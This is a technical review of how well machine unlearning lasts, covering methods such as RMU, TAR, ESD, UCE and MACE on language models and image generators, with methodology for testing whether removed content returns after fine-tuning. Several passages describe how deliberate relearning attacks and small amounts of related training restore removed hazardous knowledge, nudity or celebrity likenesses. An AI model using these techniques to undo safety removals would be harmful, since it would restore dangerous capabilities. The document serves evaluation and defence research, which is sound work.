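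An earlier version of the birthday collection had given the opposite result: retraining appeared to restore the forgotten facts. That version listed a few names twice, with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for those two methods. To check the corrected collection, they retrained a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on the test part was 31.2%, equivalent to 49 correct answers out of 157. Luck could explain much of the excess over 25%, because their usual procedure tries six learning rates, scores the model after each of six epochs and keeps the best result.

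They also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew remained in the model. They taught a model the birthdays while training only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning on only the second half, so the facts had to remain in the first half. The model's score on the birthdays still fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought the score back to 83%.

A method might pass this test without removing anything if it hid every fact in a different part of the network. Deeb and Roger also note that a capability such as coding doesn't divide into independent pieces. A face doesn't either, because a model retrained on half of the photographs of Jennifer Aniston would learn what she looks like in the other half. For image generators, a tester could instead remove ten celebrities, retrain the model on eight of them and test whether it can generate the other two.

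### Changing the split and the format

A single split can mislead when a method treats parts of the forget set differently. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) unlearned facts in stages, first group A while retaining B and C, then A and B while retaining C, and finally all three. Retraining on B brought back C but not A, so the model would have passed a test that held out A but failed one that held out C. Qian and colleagues therefore retrain on every combination of groups that leaves at least one to test, which takes six runs for three groups.

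They also found that raw text on the subject restored more than multiple-choice questions did, by about 5 points on average for ordinary RMU. Deeb and Roger compared questions with short plain-text statements of the facts, and recovered more with questions. It seems safest to try both questions and longer text.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied the held-out test to newer methods on Llama 3.1 8B. The original model scored 57.6% on hazardous computer-security questions. Retraining raised an RMU model's score from 28.7% to 54.6%, but it raised the score of a model unlearned with their best combination of techniques only from 25.9% to 31.6%. That model kept almost all of its general knowledge, so a model can pass the test and still be usable.

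Their headline measure, the rise after retraining, exaggerates the difference in one comparison, though. Without the new technique, the same combination rose 17.0 points, from 20.2% to 37.2%, compared with 5.7 points with it. The rises differ by more than 11 points, but the final scores differ by only 5.6. The model without the technique started below the guessing level, so part of its rise was only a return to that level.

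### Settings that change the verdict

Even with the data fixed, the tester must still choose training settings such as the number of steps and the learning rate (the size of each weight change). Too few steps or too low a rate may leave the suppression in place. Too high a rate can damage the model, which then scores badly because of the damage rather than the unlearning. Deeb and Roger searched a wide range of learning rates and training lengths on a RepNoise model and recovered as much as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

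The same learning rate can also change the weights by different amounts under different optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into weight changes. Deeb and Roger used Lion, while Qian and colleagues used Adam, so copying a learning rate from one test to the other could make the update far too weak or too strong.

Qi and colleagues showed how much such details matter by rerunning the published tests of RepNoise and TAR. The RepNoise code always presented the training data in the same order. When they shuffled the data and ran each test with five random seeds, the worst run at two of the three learning rates produced a model about as harmful as the undefended one. TAR's developers had reported that two of three fine-tuning tests failed to restore the hazardous-biology score and that the third restored it only to about 45%. Over five seeds, the highest score in each test exceeded 60%, close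 to the original model's score. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were genuine, but they happened to make the defence look stronger than it was.

Switching to a widely used public training program made recovery more consistent, even though the nominal settings were the same. For RepNoise, one likely reason is that the developers' program also trained the model on the filler that pads short texts to equal length. For TAR, the training schedule also mattered. Some of the original tests began with very large weight changes, which probably damaged the model. When the first changes were smaller, the score largely recovered.

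The choice between full fine-tuning and LoRA can also decide the result. TAR's developers found that LoRA largely defeated it, but their main table averaged 28 fine-tuning set-ups, only two of which used LoRA, so the average mostly hid the failure. For deliberate attacks, the worst result matters most, since an attacker can keep trying. For accidental returns, a developer also needs to know how often ordinary runs fail. Reporting the average, the worst case and the individual runs serves both purposes.

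Scoring the model only at the end of training can miss content that returns early and fades as the model adapts to the new data. *TamperTest*, a testing framework for downloadable models, therefore monitors behaviour throughout fine-tuning. Keeping only the highest of many scores can overstate how much content returned, because some scores will be high by chance. The tester should either take the highest score for the reference too, or choose the checkpoint with one set of questions and report its score on another.

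The question format affects the score. An early TAR model scored about 25% on hazardous biology in the standard format. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions into the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, it scored above 45% without any further training. The standard-format score alone would have made the removal look complete at release, and any rise after later training would have looked like the return of fully removed knowledge.

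### Collapse that looks like resistance

A model that has collapsed passes all of these tests. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, try to identify such models from their weights. Their measure, CoFi, starts with how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on a collection of texts $\mathcal{C}$ responds to each weight:

$$F_i=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{C}}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2.$$

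Listing these values for the original model gives $F$, and listing them for the unlearned model gives $F'$. The CoFi shift is the relative distance between the lists,

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}=\frac{\lVert F-F'\rVert}{\lVert F\rVert}\times 100\%.$$

Ataee and Triantafillou compute it separately for text to forget, related text to keep, and general text. A large shift on general text suggests that unlearning damaged the whole model. They then gave unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same short retraining on a small part of the text to forget. The table shows some of the results in percent. The original model scored 69.8% on hazardous biology and 65.7% on general knowledge.

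| Method | CoFi shift, forget text | CoFi shift, general text | Hazardous biology, before → after | General knowledge, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | 0.03 | 0.21 | 69.8 → 70.5 | 65.7 → 66.5 |
| RMU | 7.05 | 0.24 | 32.9 → 69.4 | 64.7 → 64.6 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43 | 0.50 | 26.9 → 68.7 | 61.4 → 64.6 |
| DPO | 7.60 | 0.22 | 64.1 → 69.8 | 64.1 → 65.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 4.17 | 15.26 | 24.7 → 24.7 | 26.8 → 28.7 |

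The rise in the biology score is not enough to judge whether unlearning lasts. Gradient ascent has the smallest rise, but its general-knowledge score is close to guessing, so the model has lost nearly everything. ATU also shows almost no rise, because it never removed the content. RMU and its variant Adaptive-RMU left a working model, but nearly all the hazardous knowledge came back. Averaged over biology and computer security, their scores rose by 27.4 and 30.2 points, respectively.

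Across the 11 retrained models, a larger CoFi shift on the forget text was associated with more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65 (1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly). This is modest evidence, because it comes from one base model, one benchmark and one strength of retraining. Much of the correlation comes from three methods that barely changed the model, which left almost nothing to recover. For the five methods that changed the model without severely damaging it, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.3, though five points are too few to support any conclusion.

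All five of those methods ended within about a point of the original biology score, so how much each regained depended mainly on how much it had suppressed. DPO, a preference-training method related to NPO, regained little because it had removed little. CoFi can help spot models that need a closer look, but it can't replace the retraining test, and even its warning of collapse is imperfect. On a different model, Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent fell into the "globally destructive" class but still regained 16.5 points.

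A more direct check is to teach the unlearned model something new and harmless, such as a set of invented birthdays, using the same settings as the later update. If it learns them much more slowly than the reference model does, its resistance to relearning the removed content is weak evidence of lasting unlearning. Damage also may not show up as a low score. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) reports that stronger unlearning reduced recovery when users asked models to correct themselves. But those models had almost stopped changing their answers, which suggests rigidity more than forgetting.

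### How many samples are enough

Tests on image generators usually count how many pictures show the removed concept. Suppose each picture independently shows it with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ pictures in a row are clean is $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

With 100 clean pictures, the bound is 2.95%, so the concept could still appear in about one in 34 pictures. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean pictures. Both figures assume a perfect detector. If the detector recognises the concept only 80% of the time, the bound from 100 pictures rises to about 3.7%.

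Generating more pictures from one fine-tuned model doesn't show whether other fine-tuning runs would restore the content. The same formula can be applied to runs instead of pictures. If none of five runs restores the content, the upper bound on the share of runs that would is 45%. Lowering the bound to 5% takes 59 runs with no restoration. Few testers can do that many runs for every update, but they can report the bound for the runs they did.

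Accuracy scores have a similar problem. With 157 questions, the 95% margin on a single score is up to about 8 points either way. Leakage combines four scores, so its margin could reach 16 points if their errors were independent. Using the same questions for every model usually narrows the margin, because a hard question tends to lower all the scores together.

### A test in order

1. Write down what the removal covers, which later updates it should survive, and how large a rise will count as a return.
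2. Obtain a reference or control, and check that it does clearly worse on the forget set than the original model.
3. Score the unlearned model and the reference at release, in several formats, on the removed content, related content and general ability.
4. Train both on unrelated data, then on new concepts from the same domain, then on closely related data. Check each dataset for the removed content first.
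5. If the content divides into independent facts, retrain on some and test the others, using more than one split.
6. Repeat each update with several seeds and learning rates, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning, and score throughout.
7. Check that the unlearned model can still learn harmless new material.
8. Calculate the leakage and the final gap, with their margins of error.

If the removed content clearly returns after an update that the removal was meant to survive, that is enough to reject the removal and stop testing. If nothing returns, the remaining steps are still necessary.

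The report should name the model, the removal method and the later training data. It should list every setting tried, the number of runs, and the average and worst results. It should also give the scores for both the unlearned model and the reference before and after each update, including general ability, with the number of questions or pictures and the detector's error rate.

The claim should also cover only what was tested. Qi and colleagues compare this with safe ratings, where a TL-15 label means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. An equivalent claim for an image generator might be that, after up to 1,000 steps of LoRA training on photographs of other celebrities, a removed actress appeared in none of 3,000 pictures from each of 20 models.

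## Running the test on image generators

The experiments on image generators don't use a retrained reference model, which few researchers could afford to train. The omission matters less for faces than for most content, because a model can't learn what the actor Andrew Garfield looks like from pictures of Amy Winehouse. If an unlearned model's score on Garfield rises after it trains on pictures of her, nearly all of the rise is leakage.

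The Aniston example comes from Suriyakumar and colleagues, who ran the widest of these experiments. They posted the first version of their paper in October 2024 and published the journal version in 2026.

### Seven methods and four kinds of content

Besides ESD, UCE and MACE, Suriyakumar and colleagues applied four other unlearning methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Like ESD, SDD and EraseDiff fine-tune the model until the concept's name has no more effect than an empty prompt. SalUn and SHS look for the weights that most influence the concept and fine-tune only those.

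The researchers removed four kinds of content in separate experiments, each with its own detector:

- 100 celebrities, with a face-recognition program naming the person in each picture.
- Iron Man, with a vision-language model answering whether the character was there.
- Automobiles, ships and birds together, with CLIP, a model that matches pictures to captions.
- Hate, harassment, violence and self-harm, with a classifier called Q16 that flags inappropriate pictures. The test prompts were ones that had produced such pictures at least 70% of the time.

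For the later update, the researchers trained each model on new material from the same domain. They used 250 pictures of ten other celebrities for the celebrity models, and pictures of nine other characters, including Gandalf and Daffy Duck, for the Iron Man models. For the object models, they used 40 pictures of eight things such as trout, roses and lobsters. For unsafe content, the new pictures came from prompts that Q16 had never flagged. They trained for 1,000 steps with LoRA, except on models unlearned with UCE, where they trained all the weights.

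The table gives the percentage of test pictures in which the detector found the removed content, at release and after the update.

| Method | Celebrities | Iron Man | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
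| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

UCE and EraseDiff both removed the celebrities almost completely, so the celebrity scores at release would have given a developer no reason to prefer UCE. After training on the same 250 pictures of other people, the EraseDiff model drew recognisable versions of the removed celebrities in 69.3% of pictures, compared with 0.4% for the UCE model.

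The object results may be the most worrying, because the new pictures had so little to do with the removed content. Training on forty pictures of subjects such as fish and flowers, with almost nothing about cars or ships, raised EraseDiff from 0.2% to 99.5%. This setup is closer to training on unrelated data than to training within a domain.

Some of the flat results are less reassuring than they look because the method had removed little to begin with. This is true of UCE on unsafe content and of SalUn on both objects and unsafe content. SDD has no unsafe-content score because the unlearned model could no longer generate any pictures. MACE did best on unsafe content, holding it to about 32%. The other fine-tuned models ended near 85%, which is probably about where the original model would score on prompts chosen this way.

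Suriyakumar and colleagues write that MACE shows modest resurgence on all four tasks, but its score on objects fell slightly. The Iron Man results are rough because that test used only five prompts with a few random seeds each, and MACE's score after the update has an error of nearly 17 points. Still, it seems safe to say that the character came back less readily than the celebrities did.

The researchers repeated three of the tasks on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with ESD, SDD and UCE. With ESD, the celebrity score rose from 29.1% to 92.9% and the unsafe-content score from 15.5% to 78.0%, but Iron Man did not return. UCE again kept the celebrities from returning, with their score going from 0.2% to 0.4%.

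The new celebrity pictures were machine-made, which could exaggerate how much removed content returned. If Stable Diffusion 1.4 made them, training on them would partly teach the unlearned model to imitate the original, similar to the retain-set training that brought back the atypical airplanes. This is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since other studies found that removed content returned with pictures from other sources.

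### Removed objects in pictures of something else

A removed concept can also appear when the prompt doesn't mention it, which Suriyakumar and colleagues call incidental concept resurgence. They used MACE to remove cats, trucks, automobiles, ships and birds from a model, then fine-tuned it on other objects. Given the prompt "A photo of an airplane", the model produced an automobile.

To measure how often this happens, they ran 2,000 prompts for objects the model was supposed to keep. They counted a picture only if it showed a removed object after the update and the model had not made the same mistake before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 prompts, for SDD after it removed five objects. MACE reached 0.40% and UCE 0.37%. ESD's rate was barely above zero, and SalUn, SHS and EraseDiff had no cases.

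These rates are small, and SDD's margin of error is larger than its rate. But if a busy service generated a million pictures, 0.4% would be 4,000, and a filter that blocks prompts naming the removed object would catch none of them.

Incidental resurgence doesn't follow the pattern of ordinary resurgence. EraseDiff had no incidental cases even though it drew cars almost every time a prompt asked for one, while UCE had several even though it almost never drew a car on request. A possible reason is that UCE changes what the word "automobile" does but not the model's ability to draw cars, so other words can still produce one. Some of the cases may also occur because airplanes are often photographed at airports, next to trucks and cars. The published rates don't include the original model's, so it is hard to tell how many of these vehicles are background that the original model would also have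 drawn.

### How much training it takes

Removed content began to return after very little training. Suriyakumar and colleagues removed ten celebrities with MACE, then varied the number of training steps and pictures in the later update. The recognition rate reached 12% after 20 steps with all 250 pictures, and 16% after the full 1,000 steps with only 50 pictures. More steps or more pictures raised it further.

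Removing more concepts at once made the removed content return more strongly with ESD, and the increase was steep for both celebrities and objects. The other six methods showed no such effect. This comparison wasn't possible for Iron Man, because removing a second character badly damaged the characters the models were meant to keep.

How well the removal lasted also depended on which weights ESD changed. Changing the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters the image network, made the most difference, and changing every weight helped only a little more.

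For UCE, the researchers varied which weights the later update could change. LoRA training brought back none of the removed content, while training the full weights brought back a little. Training only the cross-attention layers, which UCE edits, gave much the same result as training all the weights, with the removed celebrities below 1% in each case. UCE's later training in the main table differed from that of the other methods, but this did not give UCE an advantage, since it would have looked slightly better under LoRA.

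The subject of the new pictures matters too. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and fine-tuned the resulting model on three collections of cartoon pictures, which they had checked by hand for exposed bodies. The Pokémon collection shows mostly creatures, the Naruto collection shows people, and the third contains pictures from the website Danbooru that the researchers chose to be near the border between safe and unsafe. They also fine-tuned the original model the same way. These are the percentages of test pictures with exposed body parts when they trained all the weights.

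| Model | Before the update | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| SDD | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |

The original model, in the top row, serves as a control. It drew fewer exposed bodies after each update, so training on the cartoons did not by itself increase nudity. The rises in the other rows must therefore come mainly from the removal wearing off, which happened more when the new pictures were closer to the removed content. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) likewise found that leading unlearning methods lose much of their effect once a model is trained on harmless data (*Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*).

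Kim and colleagues also generated pictures every 200 steps during the Pokémon training. Nudity returned in the early steps, before the pictures had taken on the cartoon style. A user who gave up early because the style hadn't appeared could end up with a less safe model than one who kept training.

The results with LoRA were mixed. When both ESD and the Pokémon update used LoRA, the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as unsafe rose from 3.9% to 20.0%. When ESD changed the full weights and only the update used LoRA, the share went from 9.2% to 8.9%, so the removed content did not return. ESD would have passed a test that covered only the second combination.

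### Ten new concepts in a row

In practice, a model learns new things one at a time, some weeks apart. In the closest test of this, reported in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025) removed one concept from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then taught the model ten new ones in sequence, checking along the way whether the removed concept had come back.

When the removed concept was a golf ball, the new concepts were golf club, golf tee, driving range, miniature golf, tennis ball, baseball glove, soccer ball, frisbee, yoga mat and piano keyboard. The language model GPT-4o generated this list and 50 prompts for each concept, under instructions never to mention golf balls. Another image generator, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, turned the prompts into images. The unlearned model trained on each set of 50 images for eight epochs before moving to the next.

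A picture of a driving range is likely to contain golf balls, and training on it would reteach the concept. The researchers therefore used negative prompts, which tell the generator what to leave out, and ran a classifier over the pictures to discard any that still showed golf balls. How well this worked depends on the classifier. With only 50 pictures per concept and eight passes through each, a handful of missed golf balls could matter.

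They then generated 100 pictures from 20 golf-ball prompts and scored them in two ways. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt, and the accuracy is the share of pictures in which a separate classifier finds a golf ball. The revival point combines them. If $S_n$ and $A_n$ are the CLIP score and the accuracy after $n$ new concepts, and $S_{\text{orig}}$ is the original model's CLIP score, then

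$$\text{revival point}=\min\{\,n:\; S_n\ge S_{\text{orig}}-0.02 \ \text{ and }\ A_n\ge 0.3\,\}.$$

The concept counts as revived once the pictures match their prompts nearly as well as the original model's did and at least 30% of them show the concept. An R in the table means this didn't happen within ten concepts. The accuracies for the golf ball are below, in percent. The original model scored 98.

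| Method | Release | After 4 | After 7 | After 10 | Revival point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0 | 34 | 53 | 54 | 4 |
| SalUn | 0 | 35 | 53 | 46 | 3 |
| MACE | 0 | 11 | 15 | 15 | R |
| UCE | 1 | 1 | 10 | 11 | R |
| Receler | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | R |
| SPM | 29 | 65 | 63 | 53 | 0 |
| CA | 63 | 63 | 95 | 96 | 0 |

ESD-u is the variant of ESD that changes the weights outside the cross-attention layers. At release, its CLIP score was 0.26 and none of its pictures showed a golf ball. The original model's CLIP score was 0.33, so the threshold for ESD-u was 0.31. After ESD-u learned four new concepts, its CLIP score was 0.32 and 34% of its pictures showed golf balls, which passed both thresholds. By the seventh concept, about half of its pictures showed golf balls, and the last three concepts made no difference.

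A revival point of 0 means that the concept never went away, not that it returned quickly. The model trained with CA, which teaches it to treat the concept as a more general one, still drew golf balls in 63% of its pictures at release. SPM's revival point of 0 is slightly odd because its score of 29% is just under the threshold, but rounding may explain it. CA did change something in the model, because the score later rose from 63% to 96%. Anyone comparing revival points alone would miss both the failure at release and the later loss of whatever CA had achieved.

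An R can mislead in the other direction. UCE's accuracy rose from 1% to 11%, so golf balls appeared in about one picture in nine. That would be a failure for a developer with a legal duty to remove something. The nudity results are much worse. MACE's accuracy rose from 16% at release to 68% after four new concepts and 70% after ten, compared with 95% for the original model. *The Illusion of Unlearning* still gives it an R, because its CLIP score never rose above 0.23 and the threshold was 0.30. Receler also has an R, although its accuracy rose from 0% to 61%. The pictures evidently matched their prompts poorly but still showed naked people. For content that is harmful in itself, accuracy should count regardless of the CLIP score.

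The order in which the models learned the new concepts is unclear. *The Illusion of Unlearning* describes it in one place as increasing similarity to the removed concept and in another as increasing distance from it. If the nearest concepts came first, ESD-u's golf balls returned after the model learned golf clubs, tees, driving ranges and miniature golf. If the furthest came first, they returned after something like piano keyboards, yoga mats, frisbees and soccer balls, which would be much more alarming. The order doesn't affect the final scores, but it does affect any claim about how closely related the new concepts must be to bring back the removed one.

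### Why UCE holds for names and fails for styles

The two studies agree most about UCE, which is also the method whose results vary most with the type of concept. These are its percentage accuracies in the ten-concept test.

| Removed concept | Original | Release | After 4 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu | 100 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 100 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Golf ball | 98 | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Brad Pitt | 68 | 4 | 5 | 24 |
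| Lionel Messi | 71 | 24 | 32 | 36 |
| Angelina Jolie | 92 | 34 | 32 | 36 |
| Van Gogh style | 98 | 31 | 53 | 53 |
| Cartoon style | 76 | 50 | 64 | 55 |
| Picasso style | 98 | 51 | 70 | 70 |

Removed objects mostly do not return, as Suriyakumar and colleagues also found. The results for celebrities are less clear. For Jolie, three quite different methods have a release score of exactly 34%, which suggests that the classifier may misidentify someone else as her in about a third of pictures. If so, UCE removed her and she did not return. The rise for Brad Pitt, from 4% to 24%, is harder to attribute to classifier error. It is also far above the 0.4% in the study of 100 celebrities, though that study used a different detector and a different update.

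UCE fails on all three styles before any later training, so each has a revival point of 0. That score understates UCE's effect on Van Gogh. UCE cut the accuracy from 98% to 31%, and training on the first four new concepts then raised it to 53%.

The most likely reason for the difference is that UCE changes only how the model processes particular words, which works well if the model produces the concept almost entirely in response to its name. Suriyakumar and colleagues make this argument about celebrities. They contrast celebrities with unsafe content, which has no single name and on which UCE did badly in their tests too.

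A style lies somewhere between the two. It has a name, but many other words can also evoke it. The Van Gogh test prompts ask for sunflowers in a vase, wheat fields, a starry night and a café at dusk, and nine of the 20 contain the word "swirling". A model that had lost the name could still produce the style from most of these prompts. A model trained on his contemporaries and imitators, but never on a Van Gogh, very possibly could too, but its score is unknown without a retrained reference. Some of the 31% at release may therefore not be a failure of unlearning.

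UCE's results also depend on its settings, including the replacement concept. George and colleagues replaced "golf ball" with "outdoor activity", which left a release score of 1%. In another study on the same base model, a UCE-edited model still produced recognisable golf balls in 68.5% of pictures. The two studies used different classifiers, but that seems unlikely to account for such a gap.

### Bringing a concept back on purpose

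*Erased or Dormant?* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) tests whether ESD and UCE can be deliberately reversed. Its later training targets the removed concept, so it does not test benign relearning, but it can help determine whether UCE deletes a concept or only blocks access to it.

Liu and Zhang removed ten objects and five artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tried to restore them in two ways. One was DreamBooth, a common technique that teaches a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The other, which they call the ESD-attack, runs ESD backwards. Where ESD trains the model to move away from the concept, the attack trains it towards

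$$\epsilon_{\text{anchor}}+\gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{concept}}-\epsilon_{\text{blank}}),$$

where $\epsilon_{\text{anchor}}$ is the noise prediction for a broader prompt, such as "a photo of a building" if the removed concept is a church, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the push. The attack took about 200 training steps. Restoring one object took around four minutes with DreamBooth and six with the ESD-attack, on a single consumer graphics card.

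An image classifier recognised the ten objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures, on average.

| Removal method | Release | After ESD-attack | After DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

Liu and Zhang report 59.0% in their text for the ESD-attack on UCE, but the ten separate results average 48.8%. Removed styles also returned. For ESD, removal lowered the average match between pictures and style descriptions from 0.219 to 0.093, and the ESD-attack raised it to 0.217.

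How much this proves depends on where the attack gets its three predictions. If they come from the unlearned model, nothing outside the model taught it the concept, and the recovery is strong evidence that the weights still held it. If they come from the original model, the attack amounts to copying the concept back, and a model that had never seen a French horn could learn one the same way. The paper's notation suggests the original model, although Liu and Zhang describe the attack as using signals inside the unlearned model. DreamBooth has the same problem because it supplies pictures of the object. Four to six minutes seems very fast for learning an object from nothing, but there is no retrained model to compare it with.

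Even so, the UCE results suggest that the method does not delete the concept. The score for French horn rose from 2.5% at release to 99.3% after the ESD-attack, which is essentially its original score. This is expected, because UCE does not change the part of the network that generates the image. UCE's durability under ordinary updates is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone. More likely, the block is in a part of the model that harmless training seldom changes. That may satisfy someone who wants to keep a celebrity's likeness out of a company's pictures, but it should not satisfy a developer worried about deliberate misuse.

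*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports similar results from a later experiment, which used 100 steps of LoRA training on 2,000 Van Gogh pictures generated by the original Stable Diffusion 1.4. After this training, ESD, SPM, UCE and ConceptPrune kept the style out of only 1.5% to 18.5% of pictures. The paper's own method had kept it out of 99% before this training and fell to 0%. The exception was AdvUnlearn, which fell only from 92% to 72.5%. AdvUnlearn changes the text encoder, the part that turns the prompt into numbers, whereas the LoRA modules were attached to the image network. That may explain some of its resistance, and training the text encoder as well might remove it.

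### Newer image models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) notes that researchers designed and evaluated most concept-removal methods mainly on this family of models. Newer generators such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1 replace the older U-Net design with a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. No published test appears to apply an unlearning method to FLUX, train the resulting model on harmless pictures and check whether the removed concept returns.

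The closest experiment is in *Safety Alignment Backfires*. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned FLUX.1 on the Pokémon pictures for 2,000 steps, using prompts that mentioned an artist's signature. The share of generated pictures with signatures rose from 3% to 25%, although the Pokémon pictures had none. After 1,500 steps, the model also seemed more likely to draw undressed people, but the paper shows only examples of this and gives no rates.

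Nobody had unlearned anything from FLUX. The researchers assume that its developer had trained it to avoid such content, but the developer has not published whether or how it did so. The signatures may also have appeared because the training had just shifted the model from a photographic style to cartoons, and drawings carry signatures more often than photographs do. The result is consistent with concept resurgence on FLUX but does not establish it.

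Deliberate relearning on FLUX is better documented. In *Concept Score Relearning*, Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed nudity from both FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the same six methods, adapted where necessary. They then trained each unlearned model to copy the original model's response to the removed concept. Averaged over the methods, the rate of explicit nudity rose from 7.6% to 50.5% on FLUX and from 8.6% to 40.3% on Stable Diffusion. This shows that the content is easy to put back, but because the original model acted as the teacher, it doesn't show how much of the content remained after unlearning.

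The methods ranked differently on the two models. MACE was the most resistant of the six on Stable Diffusion, with 20.0% after relearning, but the least resistant on FLUX, with 58.3%. ESD was the most resistant on FLUX, with 33.3%, but only middling on Stable Diffusion. A version of MACE rebuilt for a different network is perhaps not really the same method, which makes the older results hard to rely on.

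The older methods don't work directly on some newer models. Z-Image, a generator released in 2025, processes the words and the picture as one sequence with the same weights. Jiang, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Z-Erase* that it has no separate cross-attention layers, the part that UCE, ESD and MACE edit. When they applied earlier fine-tuning methods directly, the model produced noise. They then built a framework that confines the changes to the text side, which let the older methods run, but UCE still distorted the pictures badly. Their main experiments test removal with different prompts and don't include later harmless training.

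Harmless training brought removed content back on both versions of Stable Diffusion, and it would be surprising if a change of architecture alone prevented this. But the percentages, the number of steps and the ranking of the methods apply only to the models on which researchers measured them. This limit matters most for UCE's good record with names, which probably depends on a small set of matrices through which every word of the prompt must pass. A model like Z-Image has no such matrices to edit.

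## Running the test on language models

In *Jogging the Memory of Unlearned Models Through Targeted Relearning Attacks*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that training a language model on a little harmless text can bring back content it has unlearned. They first called this a targeted relearning attack, then renamed it benign relearning in the version published at the ICLR conference in 2025. They considered a person who wants the content back and can fine-tune the model, either directly or through a company's paid service. But the training works the same way whatever the person wants, and someone building a chatbot for Harry Potter fans might well choose similar text.

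### A novel restored by facts about its characters

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* until it could recite them. They then made it unlearn the paragraphs, using gradient ascent, NPO or gradient difference (gradient ascent plus ordinary training on text to keep). For the later update, they had a GPT model write a short essay containing general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their birthdays and what their wands are made of, but nothing from the eight paragraphs.

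The test used 15 passages of 80 words each. The model received the first half of each passage and had to write the second half. The researchers scored the results with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come between them.

| Removal method | Before unlearning | Release | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
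| Gradient ascent | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.78 |
| Gradient difference | 0.84 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

A model can't learn forty words of a novel in order from an essay about its characters, so nearly all of the rise is leakage. Given the start of a sentence about owls bringing letters from Harry's friends, the updated model finished it word for word. Other passages came back scrambled. When the prompt described Harry wondering why Ron and Hermione were busy and he was not, the model continued with phrases about his owl Hedwig from another part of the excerpt.

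Hazardous knowledge also returned after training on general, publicly available material about the same fields, although that material did not directly answer the test questions.

Hu and colleagues ran a control on TOFU, the collection of invented authors, to check that the model wasn't learning the answers from the later data. They removed ten authors from Phi-1.5, retrained it on one book title by each, and asked it for the authors' other books. The unlearned model's success rate reached 40%, while a copy of Phi-1.5 that had learned only the single titles scored 0%. This rules out the possibility that the model could infer the other titles from the one it was given, although the copy isn't quite a retrained reference because it had never learned the other 190 authors either.

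In the same experiment, the removed title "Le Petit Sultan" came back and then disappeared again. After 15 steps of retraining, the model answered with a nonsense title, and after 30 steps it gave the right one. After 48 steps it gave a garbled version of the title in the training data.

Removed content is also more likely to return when it is strongly linked to the later data. Hu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on strings of common first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark", made it unlearn them, and retrained it on strings that stopped at "Anthony". With seven copies of the pair in the original data, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" in every test after 17 steps. With three copies it did so in 23% of tests, and with one copy it never did. If real text behaves like this, famous phrases and well-known people are more likely to return than something the model read once.

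For RMU, the result depended on the test format. On Zephyr-7B, another chat model, RMU lowered multiple-choice accuracy on hazardous subjects from 51.8% to 30.9%, and later training raised it to 48.1%. GPT-4 also scored the model's written answers from 1 to 10. That score fell from 5.9 to 1.9 with RMU and recovered only to 2.2 after the later training, because most of the answers repeated one word or piece of a word. When the researchers set the layer that RMU had corrupted to zero before the same training, the written score rose to 4.8, though multiple-choice accuracy reached only 40.3%. Evidently the model still held much of the knowledge, and the damaged layer was preventing it from writing that knowledge down.

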